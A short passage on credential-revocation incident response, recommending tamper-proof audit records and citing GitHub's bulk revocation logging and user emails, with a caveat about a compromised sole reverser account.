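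Records of each revocation should go to a system that the person revoking cannot change. According to GitHub's *Self-service credential revocation for incident response* (2026), GitHub writes bulk revocations to an audit log and emails the affected users, so many people learn of an unexpected shutdown at once. Those emails will not help if a thief is using the account of the only person authorized to reverse the shutdown.
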